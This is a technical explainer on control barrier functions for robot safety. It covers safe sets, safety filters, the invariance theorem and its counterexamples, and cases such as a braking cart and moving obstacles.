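# What a control barrier function safety guarantee does and does not establish

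## What is a control barrier function, and what does "safe" mean in its theory?

A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a machine. The number is zero or more inside a region that the designer has chosen as safe, and negative outside it. A controller that stops this number from falling too fast keeps the machine inside the region. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) covers applications to adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, quadrotors and walking robots. Much of the method's appeal comes from a theorem that the machine never leaves the region if certain conditions hold. Those conditions are easy to assume but often hard to check. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) describes a recurring gap between papers that assume a safe controller exists and the work of constructing one for a machine with limited motors and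 brakes.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is on a straight track that ends in a wall. Its state x = (p, v) consists of its distance p to the wall, in metres, and its velocity v, which is negative while the cart rolls toward the wall. The state contains everything about the present needed to predict the cart's motion once the inputs are known. The input u is the acceleration that the motor and brakes produce, which is limited to u_max = 2 m/s² in either direction. Inputs within that limit are called admissible, and U is the set of all admissible inputs. The distance changes at the rate v and the velocity at the rate u.

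The theory covers any machine whose equations have the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The term f(x), the drift, is what the state does when the input is zero, and g(x) is the leverage that the input has. For the cart, f = (v, 0) and g = (0, 1). Such a system is control-affine: f and g may be as nonlinear in x as they like, but u enters only to the first power.

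A feedback controller is a function u = k(x) that maps the current state to an input. Substituting k(x) for u in the equation gives the closed-loop system, which has no free input. If f, g and k are locally Lipschitz, exactly one trajectory starts from each state. Locally Lipschitz means that, near any state, a function's value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state.

### The constraint set and the safe set

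The constraint set S contains the states that break no safety requirement at this instant. For the cart, S is p ≥ 0. A state in S can still lead to an unavoidable violation. A cart 3 m from the wall and rolling toward it at 4 m/s is in S, but at full braking it needs v²/(2u_max) = 4 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that speed, orientation or a nearby moving object can likewise make a collision unavoidable while a robot is still at a distance from the obstacle.

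The controller therefore needs a smaller set to defend. The safe set C is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, for a function h that the designer supplies. A good choice for the cart is

h(p, v) = p − v²/(2u_max) when v < 0, and h(p, v) = p when v ≥ 0,

which is the length of track that would be left over after an emergency stop. At 10 m and 4 m/s toward the wall, h is 6; at 3 m and the same speed it is −1. Kim derives the same boundary for this example and notes that it encloses the largest set that the cart can be sure of staying in. For most robots no such formula exists, and Derajić notes that computing the largest set numerically takes too long to repeat for every new environment.

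Only the sign of h determines whether a state is safe, so the theory gives no basis for calling a state with h = 6 metres "safer" than one with h = 2 metres. The function 100h describes exactly the same set C, and *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) shows that one can change the values and gradients of h inside C arbitrarily without changing the set.

A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it for as long as the trajectory exists. This is a property of a closed loop, so it depends on the chosen controller. A set is controlled invariant if, from each of its states, some admissible input signal keeps the state in the set. This depends on the machine and its actuators, but not on the choice of controller. The cart's S is not controlled invariant, as the example of the cart at 3 m shows. Its C is controlled invariant, because full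 braking from any state in C stops the cart at or before the wall. But C is not forward invariant under a controller that always accelerates toward the wall, so showing that C is controlled invariant does not show that a particular controller keeps the cart in C.

In *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* by Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025), a safe set must be invariant and also lie inside S. Invariance alone does not rule out collisions, because a controller can keep a cart inside a region that has the wall running through it.

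### The barrier condition

To keep h from going negative, the controller has to know how h changes along the motion. By the chain rule, the time derivative of h is the gradient of h multiplied by ẋ, and substituting the control-affine model splits it into two parts:

ḣ(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

The Lie derivatives L_f h and L_g h are ∇h·f and ∇h·g. L_f h is the rate at which the drift changes h, and L_g h is how much each unit of input adds to that rate. For the cart moving at 4 m/s toward the wall, L_f h = −4, so coasting reduces the margin h by 4 metres per second. L_g h = |v|/u_max = 2, so each 1 m/s² of braking raises ḣ by 2 metres per second. Full braking, at 2 m/s², therefore brings ḣ to zero.

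The oldest condition on how fast h may fall applies only at the boundary of C. Ames and colleagues trace it to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, C is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. This condition determines whether a given closed loop is safe, but it does not constrain the controller until the state reaches the boundary. Some later methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in C. This keeps the state in C, but it also makes every smaller region {h ≥ c} invariant, so the cart would have to brake at full force whenever it rolled toward the wall, even from a kilometre away.

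The modern barrier condition lies between the two:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The condition allows h to fall, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks as the state nears the boundary and is zero on it. The function α sets this maximum rate for each value of h. It must be an extended class-K function, meaning it is continuous and strictly increasing on the whole real line, with α(0) = 0. The most common choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0, which lets h fall at a rate of at most γ times its current value per second. For the cart rolling toward the wall, the condition becomes u ≥ u_max(1 − γh/|v|). The table gives this lower limit on u at a speed of 4 m/s, with positive numbers meaning braking.

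| Distance p | h | Lowest permitted u, γ = 1 per second | Lowest permitted u, γ = 0.25 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | −1 m/s² | 1.25 m/s² |
| 6 m | 2 | 1 m/s² | 1.75 m/s² |
| 5 m | 1 | 1.5 m/s² | 1.875 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

At 10 m, the cart may still speed up toward the wall with γ = 1 but must already brake quite hard with γ = 0.25. Kim describes the general trade-off: a steep α lets the machine come close quickly but then requires a lot of force from its actuators, while a shallow one slows the machine far from any danger and can keep it from approaching obstacles it could pass safely. Both columns end at the same number because the choice of α has no effect on the boundary. Outside C, where h is negative, the right-hand side of the condition is positive, so h must rise and the state moves back toward the set.

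A function h earns the name of control barrier function on a stated domain if, for some α, every state in that domain has an admissible input that satisfies the condition. In symbols,

sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

Until somebody has shown this, h is only a candidate barrier; afterwards it is a valid one.

### The safety filter

The barrier condition rules inputs out without picking one. The choice comes from a nominal controller, which pursues the task and may know nothing about walls. A safety filter sits between this controller and the actuators. At each state it takes the nominal input k(x) and solves

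minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. The constraint is linear because the system is control-affine. Standard solvers handle such programs quickly. The basic version in Ames and colleagues' survey puts no limits on u. If the actuators are limited, the program also needs the constraint that u lies in U.

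For a single barrier and unlimited inputs, the filter has an explicit formula, which Ong and colleagues give in a slightly more general form. The formula uses a = L_f h + L_g h k(x) + α(h), the slack that the nominal input leaves in the barrier condition. If a ≥ 0, the filter leaves the nominal input unchanged. If a < 0, it adds (−a/‖L_g h‖²)(L_g h)ᵀ, just enough to meet the condition with equality. For example, suppose the nominal controller lets the cart coast and γ = 1. At 10 m, a = −4 + 0 + 6 = 2, so the cart keeps coasting. At 5 m, a = −4 + 0 + 1 = −3, so the filter adds (3/4) × 2 = 1.5 m/s² of braking, which matches the table.

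This division of labour explains why people put such filters around learned controllers. A neural network trained by trial and error may drive well, but its training does not prove how it will behave in states that did not come up during training. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, observes that learning-based controllers rarely provide strict safety guarantees. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, by Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), argues on the same grounds for a provable safety mechanism at run time. The filter needs only the network's output at the current state, so, continuity requirements aside, the invariance argument does not depend on what kind of controller produced that output. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*, by Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues (2026), describes a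 safety filter as modifying the nominal input only when the barrier constraints require it, so the network's output is applied unchanged wherever it already meets them. Engineers can also design for performance and safety separately, a theme of the review *The Safety Filter* by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023).

### Safety and liveness

The technical sense of "safe" in this theory traces back to computer science. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of property that one might prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, for instance that the program never stops with a wrong answer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that the program eventually stops. In Lamport's first worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out. The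 safety property is that neither process writes to a full buffer or reads from an empty one. Lamport proves this by showing that the program starts in a legitimate state and that every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. This proof holds even if only one of the two processes ever runs, but to prove liveness, Lamport has to exclude such executions.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, so the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen.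 "The cart never hits the wall" is a safety property, and "the cart eventually stops at the loading mark" is a liveness property. In practice, a warehouse would require both. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Control theorists applied this vocabulary to continuous motion. Ames and colleagues identify safety with invariance: if a set C is forward invariant, a trajectory that starts in C never reaches the bad states outside it. They treat asymptotic stability as a case of liveness because an asymptotically stable system eventually reaches its resting point. Reis and Aguiar (2024) adopt the same reading in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*.

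The translation is slightly inexact for both safety and liveness. Invariance of a set of states is only one kind of safety property. Alpern and Schneider's examples include first-come-first-served service, which depends on the order of past events. Meeting a deadline is also a safety property by their definition, because a missed deadline is an identifiable and irreparable event. Stability requires trajectories that start near the resting point to stay near it and converge to it, but only the convergence is liveness in the strict sense.

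A barrier guarantee covers safety but not progress toward a goal, because the barrier condition contains h, α and the model, but no term for a goal. A cart parked 10 m from the wall satisfies it forever. Designers who want progress have to specify it separately, usually through a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that the controller tries to drive to zero. Ames and colleagues combine both requirements in one quadratic program that can relax the Lyapunov inequality but not the barrier inequality, so the controller gives up progress whenever the two conflict.

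If five conditions hold, the state stays in C for as long as the trajectory exists. First, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u describes the motion exactly and in continuous time. Second, C lies inside S and the state starts in C. Third, h is continuously differentiable, and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of C. Fourth, every state in a domain containing C has an input that satisfies the barrier condition and that the actuators can deliver. Fifth, a locally Lipschitz controller applies such an input at every instant.

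## What exactly does the theorem say, and why is it true?

The survey by Ames and colleagues gives the main theorem in its now standard form. It concerns a control-affine system with locally Lipschitz f and g, a continuously differentiable function h on a domain D of states, and the safe set C inside D. There are three further hypotheses:

- The function h is a valid barrier on D, for some extended class-K function α.
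- The gradient ∇h(x) is nonzero at every boundary point of C, where h(x) = 0.
- The controller k is locally Lipschitz, and at every x in D the input k(x) is admissible and satisfies the barrier condition with this α.

Under these hypotheses, every trajectory that starts in C has h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at every later time t at which the trajectory exists.

The same function α must work for every state in D, but the input may differ from state to state. The conclusion holds for every initial state in C and every controller that meets the third hypothesis, regardless of how the controller was designed.

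### The proof for α(h) = γh

Take a start in C and write h(t) for the value of h along the trajectory. The barrier condition becomes ḣ ≥ −γh. Adding γh to both sides and multiplying by e^(γt), which is positive, gives

d/dt [e^(γt) h(t)] = e^(γt)(ḣ + γh) ≥ 0.

The quantity in brackets therefore never decreases. It equals h(0) at the start, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

If h(0) ≥ 0, the right-hand side is never negative, and neither is h(t).

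This argument has a gap, because it uses the inequality at every moment up to t, but the inequality holds only in D, and some versions of the theorem let D be no larger than C. The gap doesn't matter if h(0) > 0, since the state would have to reach h = 0 before leaving C, and the bound keeps h positive up to that moment. But a state that starts on the boundary could leave C immediately, and the inequality would then no longer apply. The theorem includes the gradient and Lipschitz conditions to handle this case.

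The simplest example is a robot on a line whose velocity is the input, so ẋ = u, with a wall at x = 0. With h = x, ḣ = u, the gradient is 1 everywhere, and the barrier condition is u ≥ −γx. Suppose the robot starts 4 m from the wall, the nominal controller drives it toward the wall at 1 m/s, and γ = 0.5 per second. The safety filter applies the larger of −1 and −0.5x, so it leaves the nominal command unchanged until the robot is 2 m from the wall and slows the robot from then on.

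| Time | Position without filter | Position with filter | Lower bound 4e^(−0.5t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 2 m | 2 m | 1.47 m |
| 4 s | 0 m | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| 6 s | −2 m | 0.27 m | 0.20 m |
| 10 s | −6 m | 0.037 m | 0.027 m |

After about 17 seconds the filtered robot is 1 mm from the wall, but it never touches the wall. Its distance stays above the lower bound because, during the first two seconds, the nominal controller drives more slowly than the barrier condition allows.

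### The general case

For other choices of α, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives a shorter proof. On the boundary, the barrier condition reduces to Nagumo's condition ḣ ≥ 0, and Nagumo's theorem then implies invariance.

*Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, gives a version of Nagumo's theorem for any closed set C and any locally Lipschitz closed loop ẋ = F(x). The set C is forward invariant if and only if, for every x in C, the distance from x + εF(x) to C is negligible compared with ε as ε → 0⁺.

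A short calculation shows why this condition is enough. Let d be the distance from the current state x to C, and let y be the point of C nearest to x. To first order, moving with the velocity at y does not lead out of C. The velocity at x differs from that at y by at most Ld, where L is the Lipschitz constant of F near these points, so d grows at a rate of at most Ld. This gives d(t) ≤ d(0)e^(Lt). If the state starts in C, d(0) = 0, so d stays zero.

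The gradient condition connects ḣ ≥ 0 to this statement about short steps. Near a boundary point where ∇h ≠ 0, the set C looks like a half-space, and ḣ = ∇h·F ≥ 0 means that F points into the half-space or along its face. Where ∇h = 0, ∇h·F is zero for every velocity F, including one that points straight out of C.

### Dropping the gradient condition or the Lipschitz condition

We can also describe the safe set of the earlier robot, with ẋ = u and a wall at x = 0, by h = x³. If the controller is u = −1 everywhere, the robot drives at the wall at constant speed, and ḣ = 3x² × (−1) = −3x². The function α(r) = 3 sign(r)|r|^(2/3) is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. For x ≥ 0, α(h) = 3(x³)^(2/3) = 3x², so ḣ = −α(h) and the barrier condition holds at every point of C. But a robot that starts at x = 1 reaches the wall after one second and goes through it.

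Konda and colleagues use this example to show that the theorem needs an assumption about the gradient. Here ∇h = 3x² vanishes at the wall, and the other assumptions hold. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues did not state the gradient condition, an omission noted in the later survey. The example meets the hypotheses printed in the 2016 paper, with D = C, so the theorem was false as stated. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, had also left out the gradient condition, but they required α to be locally Lipschitz. That excludes this example, because the slope of |r|^(2/3) is infinite at zero.

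In the second example, the gradient never vanishes, but the closed loop has more than one solution starting from zero. Let h = x, so that ∇h = 1, and let ẋ = −√|x|. With α(r) = sign(r)√|r|, the barrier condition again holds with equality for every x ≥ 0. A state that starts at x = 1 follows x(t) = (1 − t/2)² and reaches zero after two seconds. It can then stay at zero forever, leave C at once along x(t) = −t²/4, with t measured from its arrival at zero, or wait at zero for any length of time and then leave.

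This is possible because √|x| is not Lipschitz at zero. The ratio √|x|/|x| = 1/√|x| grows without limit as x approaches zero. Continuity of the closed loop guarantees that a solution exists, but not that it is unique. Konda and colleagues therefore distinguish a set that every solution stays in from a set that at least one solution stays in. The half-line x ≥ 0 has only the weaker property here. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) raises the same concern about controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each state, as safety filters do: if the closed loop has several solutions, some may leave the safe set.

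### Requiring the inequality outside C as well

Neither failure can occur if the inequality also holds on an open neighbourhood of C, which contains all states sufficiently close to each point of C, including those just outside. Suppose a trajectory left C, and let t₁ be the last time before this at which h = 0. Just after t₁, the state is still in the neighbourhood and h is negative, so −α(h) is positive. The inequality then gives ḣ > 0, so h is increasing. But h was zero at t₁, so it cannot have increased and become negative. The trajectory therefore cannot leave C.

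This proof does not use the gradient of h or the uniqueness of solutions. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adopts this version of the theorem because it needs only continuous dynamics and does not rely on Nagumo's theorem.

The two examples violate the stronger requirement. At x = −0.1, it requires ḣ ≥ 0.03 in the first example, where ḣ = −0.03, and ḣ ≥ 0.32 in the second, where ḣ = −0.32. No other α would help, because −α(h) is positive wherever h is negative, and h is falling there in both examples.

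The stronger version also covers safe sets with corners. Konda and colleagues take h = x₁x₂, for which C consists of the first and third quadrants of the plane. Their system is linear, with ẋ₁ = −ax₁ + bx₂ and ẋ₂ = cx₁ − dx₂, where a, b, c and d are nonnegative. The gradient of h is zero at the origin, where the two quadrants meet. C is still forward invariant, because ḣ = −(a + d)h + bx₂² + cx₁² ≥ −(a + d)h on the whole plane. The gradient condition is one way to complete the proof, but some safe sets do not need it.

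Published definitions differ on where the inequality must hold. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, require it only on C. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, require it on an open set containing C. The h for the cart in the previous section satisfies the condition on C but on no neighbourhood of C, because when the cart is rolling toward the wall with h < 0, full braking can only hold h constant, whereas the inequality requires h to increase. The cart's guarantee therefore has to rely on the gradient condition and a Lipschitz controller.

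### Does a Lipschitz controller exist?

The theorem assumes that the controller is locally Lipschitz. A safety filter computes its input separately at each state, so this property needs its own proof. Xu and colleagues prove it for a filter with a nominal input of zero and no input limits, provided that f, g, α and the derivative of h are locally Lipschitz and L_g h is nonzero throughout D.

The cart does not meet the last requirement, because L_g h = |v|/u_max is zero at standstill. Suppose the nominal controller always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² toward the wall, and the cart starts 4 m from the wall, rolling toward it at 4 m/s. Then h = 0, and the filter brakes fully for two seconds, until the cart comes to rest just touching the wall. At that state both L_f h and L_g h are zero, so the barrier condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which every input satisfies. The filter therefore leaves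 the nominal input unchanged, and the cart accelerates into the wall.

The barrier condition has held at every state up to and including this one. But the filter's output has jumped from +2 to −2 m/s², so the controller is not even continuous and the theorem does not apply. No exact solution continues from this state. The cart cannot stay at rest, because the input there is −2 m/s², and it cannot start moving toward the wall, because the filter would brake as soon as v became negative. A continuous controller that satisfied the barrier condition would have to keep applying +2 m/s² at this state, which would move the cart away from the wall.

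In other cases no continuous controller exists, even though every state has a suitable input. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) gives the example ẋ = x + u in the plane, where u must have length 1, like a thruster that can point anywhere but always fires at full strength. The safe set C is the unit disc, with h = 1 − ‖x‖². On the rim the drift pushes outward at speed 1, and only the input u = −x cancels it. Inside the disc, firing toward the centre satisfies the barrier condition, so h is a valid barrier on C. A continuous controller would have to map the disc onto its rim and send each rim point to the opposite one, but a classical theorem of topology rules out such a map.

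The difficulty in this example is that the average of two permitted inputs may not be permitted. If the inputs are unlimited, the average of two inputs that satisfy the barrier condition also satisfies it, because the condition is linear in u. De Sa and Ames use this to show that, for a continuous control-affine system with unlimited inputs, a smooth controller exists whenever every state in C has an input that satisfies the barrier condition with strict inequality. They build the controller by blending inputs that work at neighbouring states. It also satisfies the condition on a neighbourhood of C.

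### How long "for all time" lasts

Forward invariance covers a trajectory only while it exists, and this may not be very long. Take ẋ = x² on the safe set x ≥ 0, with h = x. Then ḣ = x² is never negative, so the barrier condition holds for any α. The solution is

x(t) = x(0)/(1 − x(0)t),

which grows without bound as t approaches 1/x(0). From x(0) = 0.5 it ends at two seconds. The trajectory never leaves C, and the theorem is correct about it, but there is no state at three seconds for the theorem to describe.

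If the closed loop is locally Lipschitz, it has a unique solution up to some maximal time, which may be finite. Ames and colleagues (2016) note that satisfying the barrier condition does not necessarily make solutions last forever. If C is compact (closed and bounded), a trajectory that stays in C cannot run off to infinity, so the solution exists for all time. If C is unbounded, such as "any position clear of the obstacle, at any speed", the proof needs a separate argument that solutions do not end in finite time. No real machine reaches infinite speed, so if a solution blows up, the model no longer describes the machine.

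### Attraction to C from outside

In the survey, the theorem also states that C is asymptotically stable in D, meaning that trajectories that start near C stay near it and approach it over time. As in the neighbourhood version, this holds because the barrier condition forces h to rise where it is negative. Xu and colleagues express this with a Lyapunov function V that is zero in C and equals −h outside. Outside C, V̇ ≤ α(−V) < 0, so V shrinks.

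With α(h) = γh, the exponential bound from the proof also applies to negative h. If the wall in the velocity-controlled robot example is only a line on the floor, the robot can start half a metre beyond it, at x = −0.5. With γ = 0.5, the barrier condition requires the robot to move back toward the line at 0.25 m/s or faster there. After 4 seconds the robot is at most 7 cm beyond the line, but it never reaches the line if the controller does only what the condition requires.

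Ames and colleagues value this property because, in practice, noise and modelling errors may push a state out of C. How large an error the guarantee tolerates is a separate question. The property requires more than invariance does, because the barrier condition must also hold outside C, and h must be able to rise there. Kolathaya and Ames illustrate this with a function that equals sin(πx/2) between −1 and 1 and is constant beyond, so the safe set is x ≥ 0. For x < −1 the function is flat, so no motion can make it rise and the barrier condition fails. They therefore take D to be the set where h exceeds its lowest value, which here is x > −1.

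Being able to keep a system inside a set does not guarantee that a continuous controller can satisfy a barrier condition. De Sa and Ames model a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes. The inputs are the rates of rotation about those two axes, so zero input leaves the satellite's orientation unchanged and keeps it inside any set of orientations that it starts in. But they show that for many compact sets, including any ball-shaped region around a target orientation, no continuous controller can satisfy a barrier condition on a neighbourhood of the set.

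Attraction to an unbounded safe set needs yet another assumption. It is not enough that all solutions exist forever, although the 2016 paper and Xu and colleagues claim attraction if either that holds or C is compact. For example, suppose a point moves through the plane with ẋ = 1 and ẏ = 0, and let h = ye^(−x). The safe set is the upper half-plane y ≥ 0, the gradient does not vanish on its boundary, and ḣ = −ye^(−x) = −h, so the barrier condition holds on the whole plane with γ = 1. Yet a point that starts at y = −1 stays at distance 1 from the safe set forever. Its h rises toward zero only because h becomes flatter as x grows.

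Konda and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that, near C, −h lie between two increasing functions of the distance to C, so that h can approach zero only if the state approaches C. This requirement holds automatically when the set of states with −δ ≤ h ≤ 0 is compact. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise adds an assumption when C is not compact.

A safe set can also repel every state outside it. Konda and colleagues give the example ẋ = x with h = x. States in x ≥ 0 stay there, while every negative state moves further away. No extended class-K function α satisfies the barrier condition for negative x, because the condition requires h to increase there and h decreases. They therefore replace α with a function μ from a broader class, requiring only that no solution of the scalar equation ẇ = −μ(w) starting at zero becomes negative. The function μ(w) = −w meets this requirement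 and certifies that the half-line x ≥ 0 is safe.

### The converse

For compact sets the theorem also has a converse. If C is compact, h is continuously differentiable with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, and some controller makes C forward invariant, then h satisfies the barrier condition on C for some α. The proof in the 2016 paper constructs α from a function a(r), defined for each r ≥ 0 as the negative of the lowest value of ḣ among the states with 0 ≤ h ≤ r. Compactness ensures that a(r) is finite. Nagumo's theorem gives ḣ ≥ 0 on the boundary, so a(0) ≤ 0. The function a never decreases, and a class-K function that lies above it serves as α.

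For example, the system ẋ = x(1 − x²) keeps the interval from −1 to 1 invariant. Taking h = 1 − x² gives ḣ = −2x²h. The construction gives a(r) = 2r(1 − r) for r up to ½ and a(r) = ½ for larger r. The line α(r) = 2r lies above both pieces, so the barrier condition holds with γ = 2.

Without compactness, ḣ may have no lower bound. Mestres and Cortés consider ẋ = xy + 1, ẏ = −y + u with the safe set x ≥ 0. On the boundary ẋ = 1, so the state always moves inward and the set is safe under any locally Lipschitz controller. But h = x is not a barrier. At x = 1, ḣ = y + 1, which can be made arbitrarily negative by decreasing y while h stays at 1, so no single value α(1) can bound it. The function e^y x describes the same set and is a barrier, because with u = 0 its derivative is e^y, which is always positive. For unbounded sets, then, the choice of function matters even when the set is safe.

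*Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) closes the gap differently, by multiplying α by a positive factor that may depend on the state. In the example of Mestres and Cortés, h = x satisfies the modified condition with α(r) = r and the factor 1 + |y|. Under the 2026 paper's regularity assumptions, the modified condition is necessary and sufficient for invariance.

Ames and colleagues conclude from the converse that the barrier condition is minimally restrictive. This is true of the definition, which requires only that some α exist. But a safety filter uses one particular α and may reject many safe inputs. With γ = 0.25 per second, the cart from the previous section already has to brake at 10 m, although it could coast for another 1.5 seconds and still stop in time.

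The converse also gives no way to find h. It assumes a set that some controller already keeps invariant and a function that describes this set. A designer usually starts with the constraint set S, which may not be controlled invariant. For the cart, getting from S to C required calculating the stopping distance.

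## Safe with respect to which set, from which starting states, in which surroundings?

The theorem takes the set C as given and holds whether C is chosen well or badly. Gessow, Thorne and Lopez (2024), in *Information Control Barrier Functions*, use one function for two opposite purposes. The function measures how well sensor readings, such as distances to beacons, determine a vehicle's position. The theorem applies both when C contains the states where this measure is above a threshold, for a vehicle that must not get lost, and when C contains the states where it is below the threshold, for a vehicle that must avoid detection.

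How well C captures what people mean by "safe" depends on whether C lies inside the constraint set S, whether S excludes every relevant hazard, and whether C is large enough for the machine to do its work. The theorem does not establish any of these conditions.

### Inside S, and large enough to be useful

A poorly chosen h can put part of C outside S. Suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.3 m must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.7 m. If h is the distance between their centres minus 0.7 m, the theorem keeps the robot's centre out of the obstacle but lets its body overlap the obstacle by up to 0.3 m. An object in a robot's gripper causes the same problem. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a box around the held object and checks the box's corners, face centres and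 midpoint. A thin hazard could still enter the box between these points.

C can also be too small. For the robot on a line whose velocity is the input, C could be the stretch within 1 cm of its charging dock at x = 5, so h = 0.01² − (x − 5)². With zero input, ḣ = 0, so the barrier condition holds throughout C, and the gradient is nonzero at both ends. The theorem therefore applies, but the robot can move only within 2 cm of track. As Kim notes, zero input keeps any system without drift inside any set it starts in.

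Milder versions of this problem affect practical designs. One family of barriers for moving obstacles uses the collision cone, the set of relative velocities that point into a disc around the obstacle. C contains the states whose relative velocity lies outside the cone. A robot 50 m from a parked obstacle and moving straight toward it at 0.1 m/s is therefore outside C.

Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu (2026), in *SC3BF*, enlarge this set by permitting an approach speed of up to κdv², where v is the robot's speed and d is the length of the tangent from the robot to the disc. For their simulated vehicle they certify κ = 0.18 s/m². A robot driving straight at a stationary obstacle is then in C if d ≥ 1/(κv), which is 5.6 m at 1 m/s and 1.6 m at its top speed of 3.5 m/s. The required distance is greater at the lower speed, even though the robot can brake at 5 m/s² and would stop from 1 m/s within 10 cm.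 The enlarged set therefore still excludes many states from which the robot could easily avoid a collision.

Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu compared their barrier with three others in 100 random scenes for each number of moving obstacles. A run failed if the quadratic program had no solution, the robot hit something, or 100 seconds passed before it reached the goal.

| Barrier | 20 obstacles | 50 obstacles | 100 obstacles |
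|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cone | 22% | 6% | 0% |
| Collision cone, solver chooses the side on which to pass | 53% | 38% | 12% |
| Parabola instead of cone | 84% | 48% | 17% |
| Enlarged set | 91% | 62% | 22% |

The first two methods have the same safe set and differ only in how they enforce it, so the size of C does not explain all of these differences. The paper's invariance theorem concerns a single obstacle, so the low success rates among 100 obstacles do not contradict it. Each obstacle adds its own inequality, and the theorem does not prove that one input can satisfy all of them.

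### Starting outside C

Forward invariance applies only to trajectories that start in C. For other starts, the theory offers at most attraction to C, which requires an input that can make h rise. When the cart is 3 m from the wall and rolling toward it at 4 m/s, h = −1 and no input can make h rise. The safety filter has no solution, and even under full braking the cart hits the wall at 2 m/s.

Where attraction does hold, the state's distance to C tends to zero, but the route there can still be unsafe. Suppose a robot moves in the plane with its velocity as input, and C is a work area of radius 1 m around the origin, with h = 1 − ‖p‖². The robot starts at (5, 0), which is in S but not in C, and a pit of radius 0.5 m, centred at (3, 0), lies between it and the work area. With a nominal input of zero and γ = 0.5 per second, the filter drives the robot straight toward the origin along ‖p‖² =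 1 + 24e^(−0.5t). The robot is in the pit from about 1.5 to 3 seconds after the start, even though h rises the whole time.

A second barrier around the pit does not solve this, because no input satisfies both barrier conditions at the near edge, (3.5, 0). The condition for the work area requires the robot to move inward there at 0.8 m/s or faster, and the condition for the pit forbids any inward motion.

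Attraction also doesn't guarantee that the state ever reaches C if α(h) = γh, as the earlier robot that never got back to its line illustrates. If instead α(h) = −c√|h| for negative h, then √|h| shrinks at a rate of at least c/2, so the state enters C within 2√|h(0)|/c seconds. However, this α has infinite slope at h = 0, so a filter that uses it may no longer be Lipschitz.

In *Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles*, Haraldsen, Wiig and colleagues (2023) encounter this problem because their filter switches on only when an obstacle comes near, and the vehicle may be outside C at that moment. In their simulations, the filter begins to adjust the speed at a clearance of 35 m and the steering at 30 m. To claim safety, they assume that these distances are large enough for the vehicle to enter C before any collision.

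### Moving obstacles

If an obstacle moves, h depends on time as well as on the robot's state. Derajić states the barrier condition for this case with an extra term, ∂h/∂t, the rate at which h changes while the robot stands still. Kim calls this term an uncontrollable "virtual drift", and it affects even robots that have no drift of their own.

Consider a robot at position p that can move in any direction at up to v_r, and an obstacle at o with top speed v_o. They collide if the distance between their centres falls below R, so let h = ‖p − o‖ − R. If n is the unit vector from the obstacle to the robot, u the robot's velocity and w the obstacle's, then

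ḣ = n·u − n·w.

The robot's best response is to move directly away from the obstacle, which makes the first term v_r. In the worst case, the obstacle heads straight for the robot and the second term is v_o, so the largest ḣ the robot can guarantee is v_r − v_o. At the boundary of C the condition requires ḣ ≥ 0, so the robot can always meet it only if v_r ≥ v_o.

A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s and an obstacle with a top speed of 1.5 m/s fail this test. With γ = 1 per second, the robot can meet the condition only while h is at least 0.5 m. In open space, no other choice of h would help, because an obstacle that always heads for the robot closes the gap by at least 0.5 m every second. A clearance of 9 m is gone within 18 seconds.

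The answer changes if the obstacle's velocity is constant. Suppose R = 1 m and the same obstacle approaches from 10 m away. The robot needs one second to move 1 m aside, while the obstacle needs six seconds to come within 1 m of the robot's original position. Kashiri and Yazıcıoğlu assume constant velocity. Their result holds for any bound on the obstacle's speed, including one above the robot's, but it does not apply to a pedestrian who turns.

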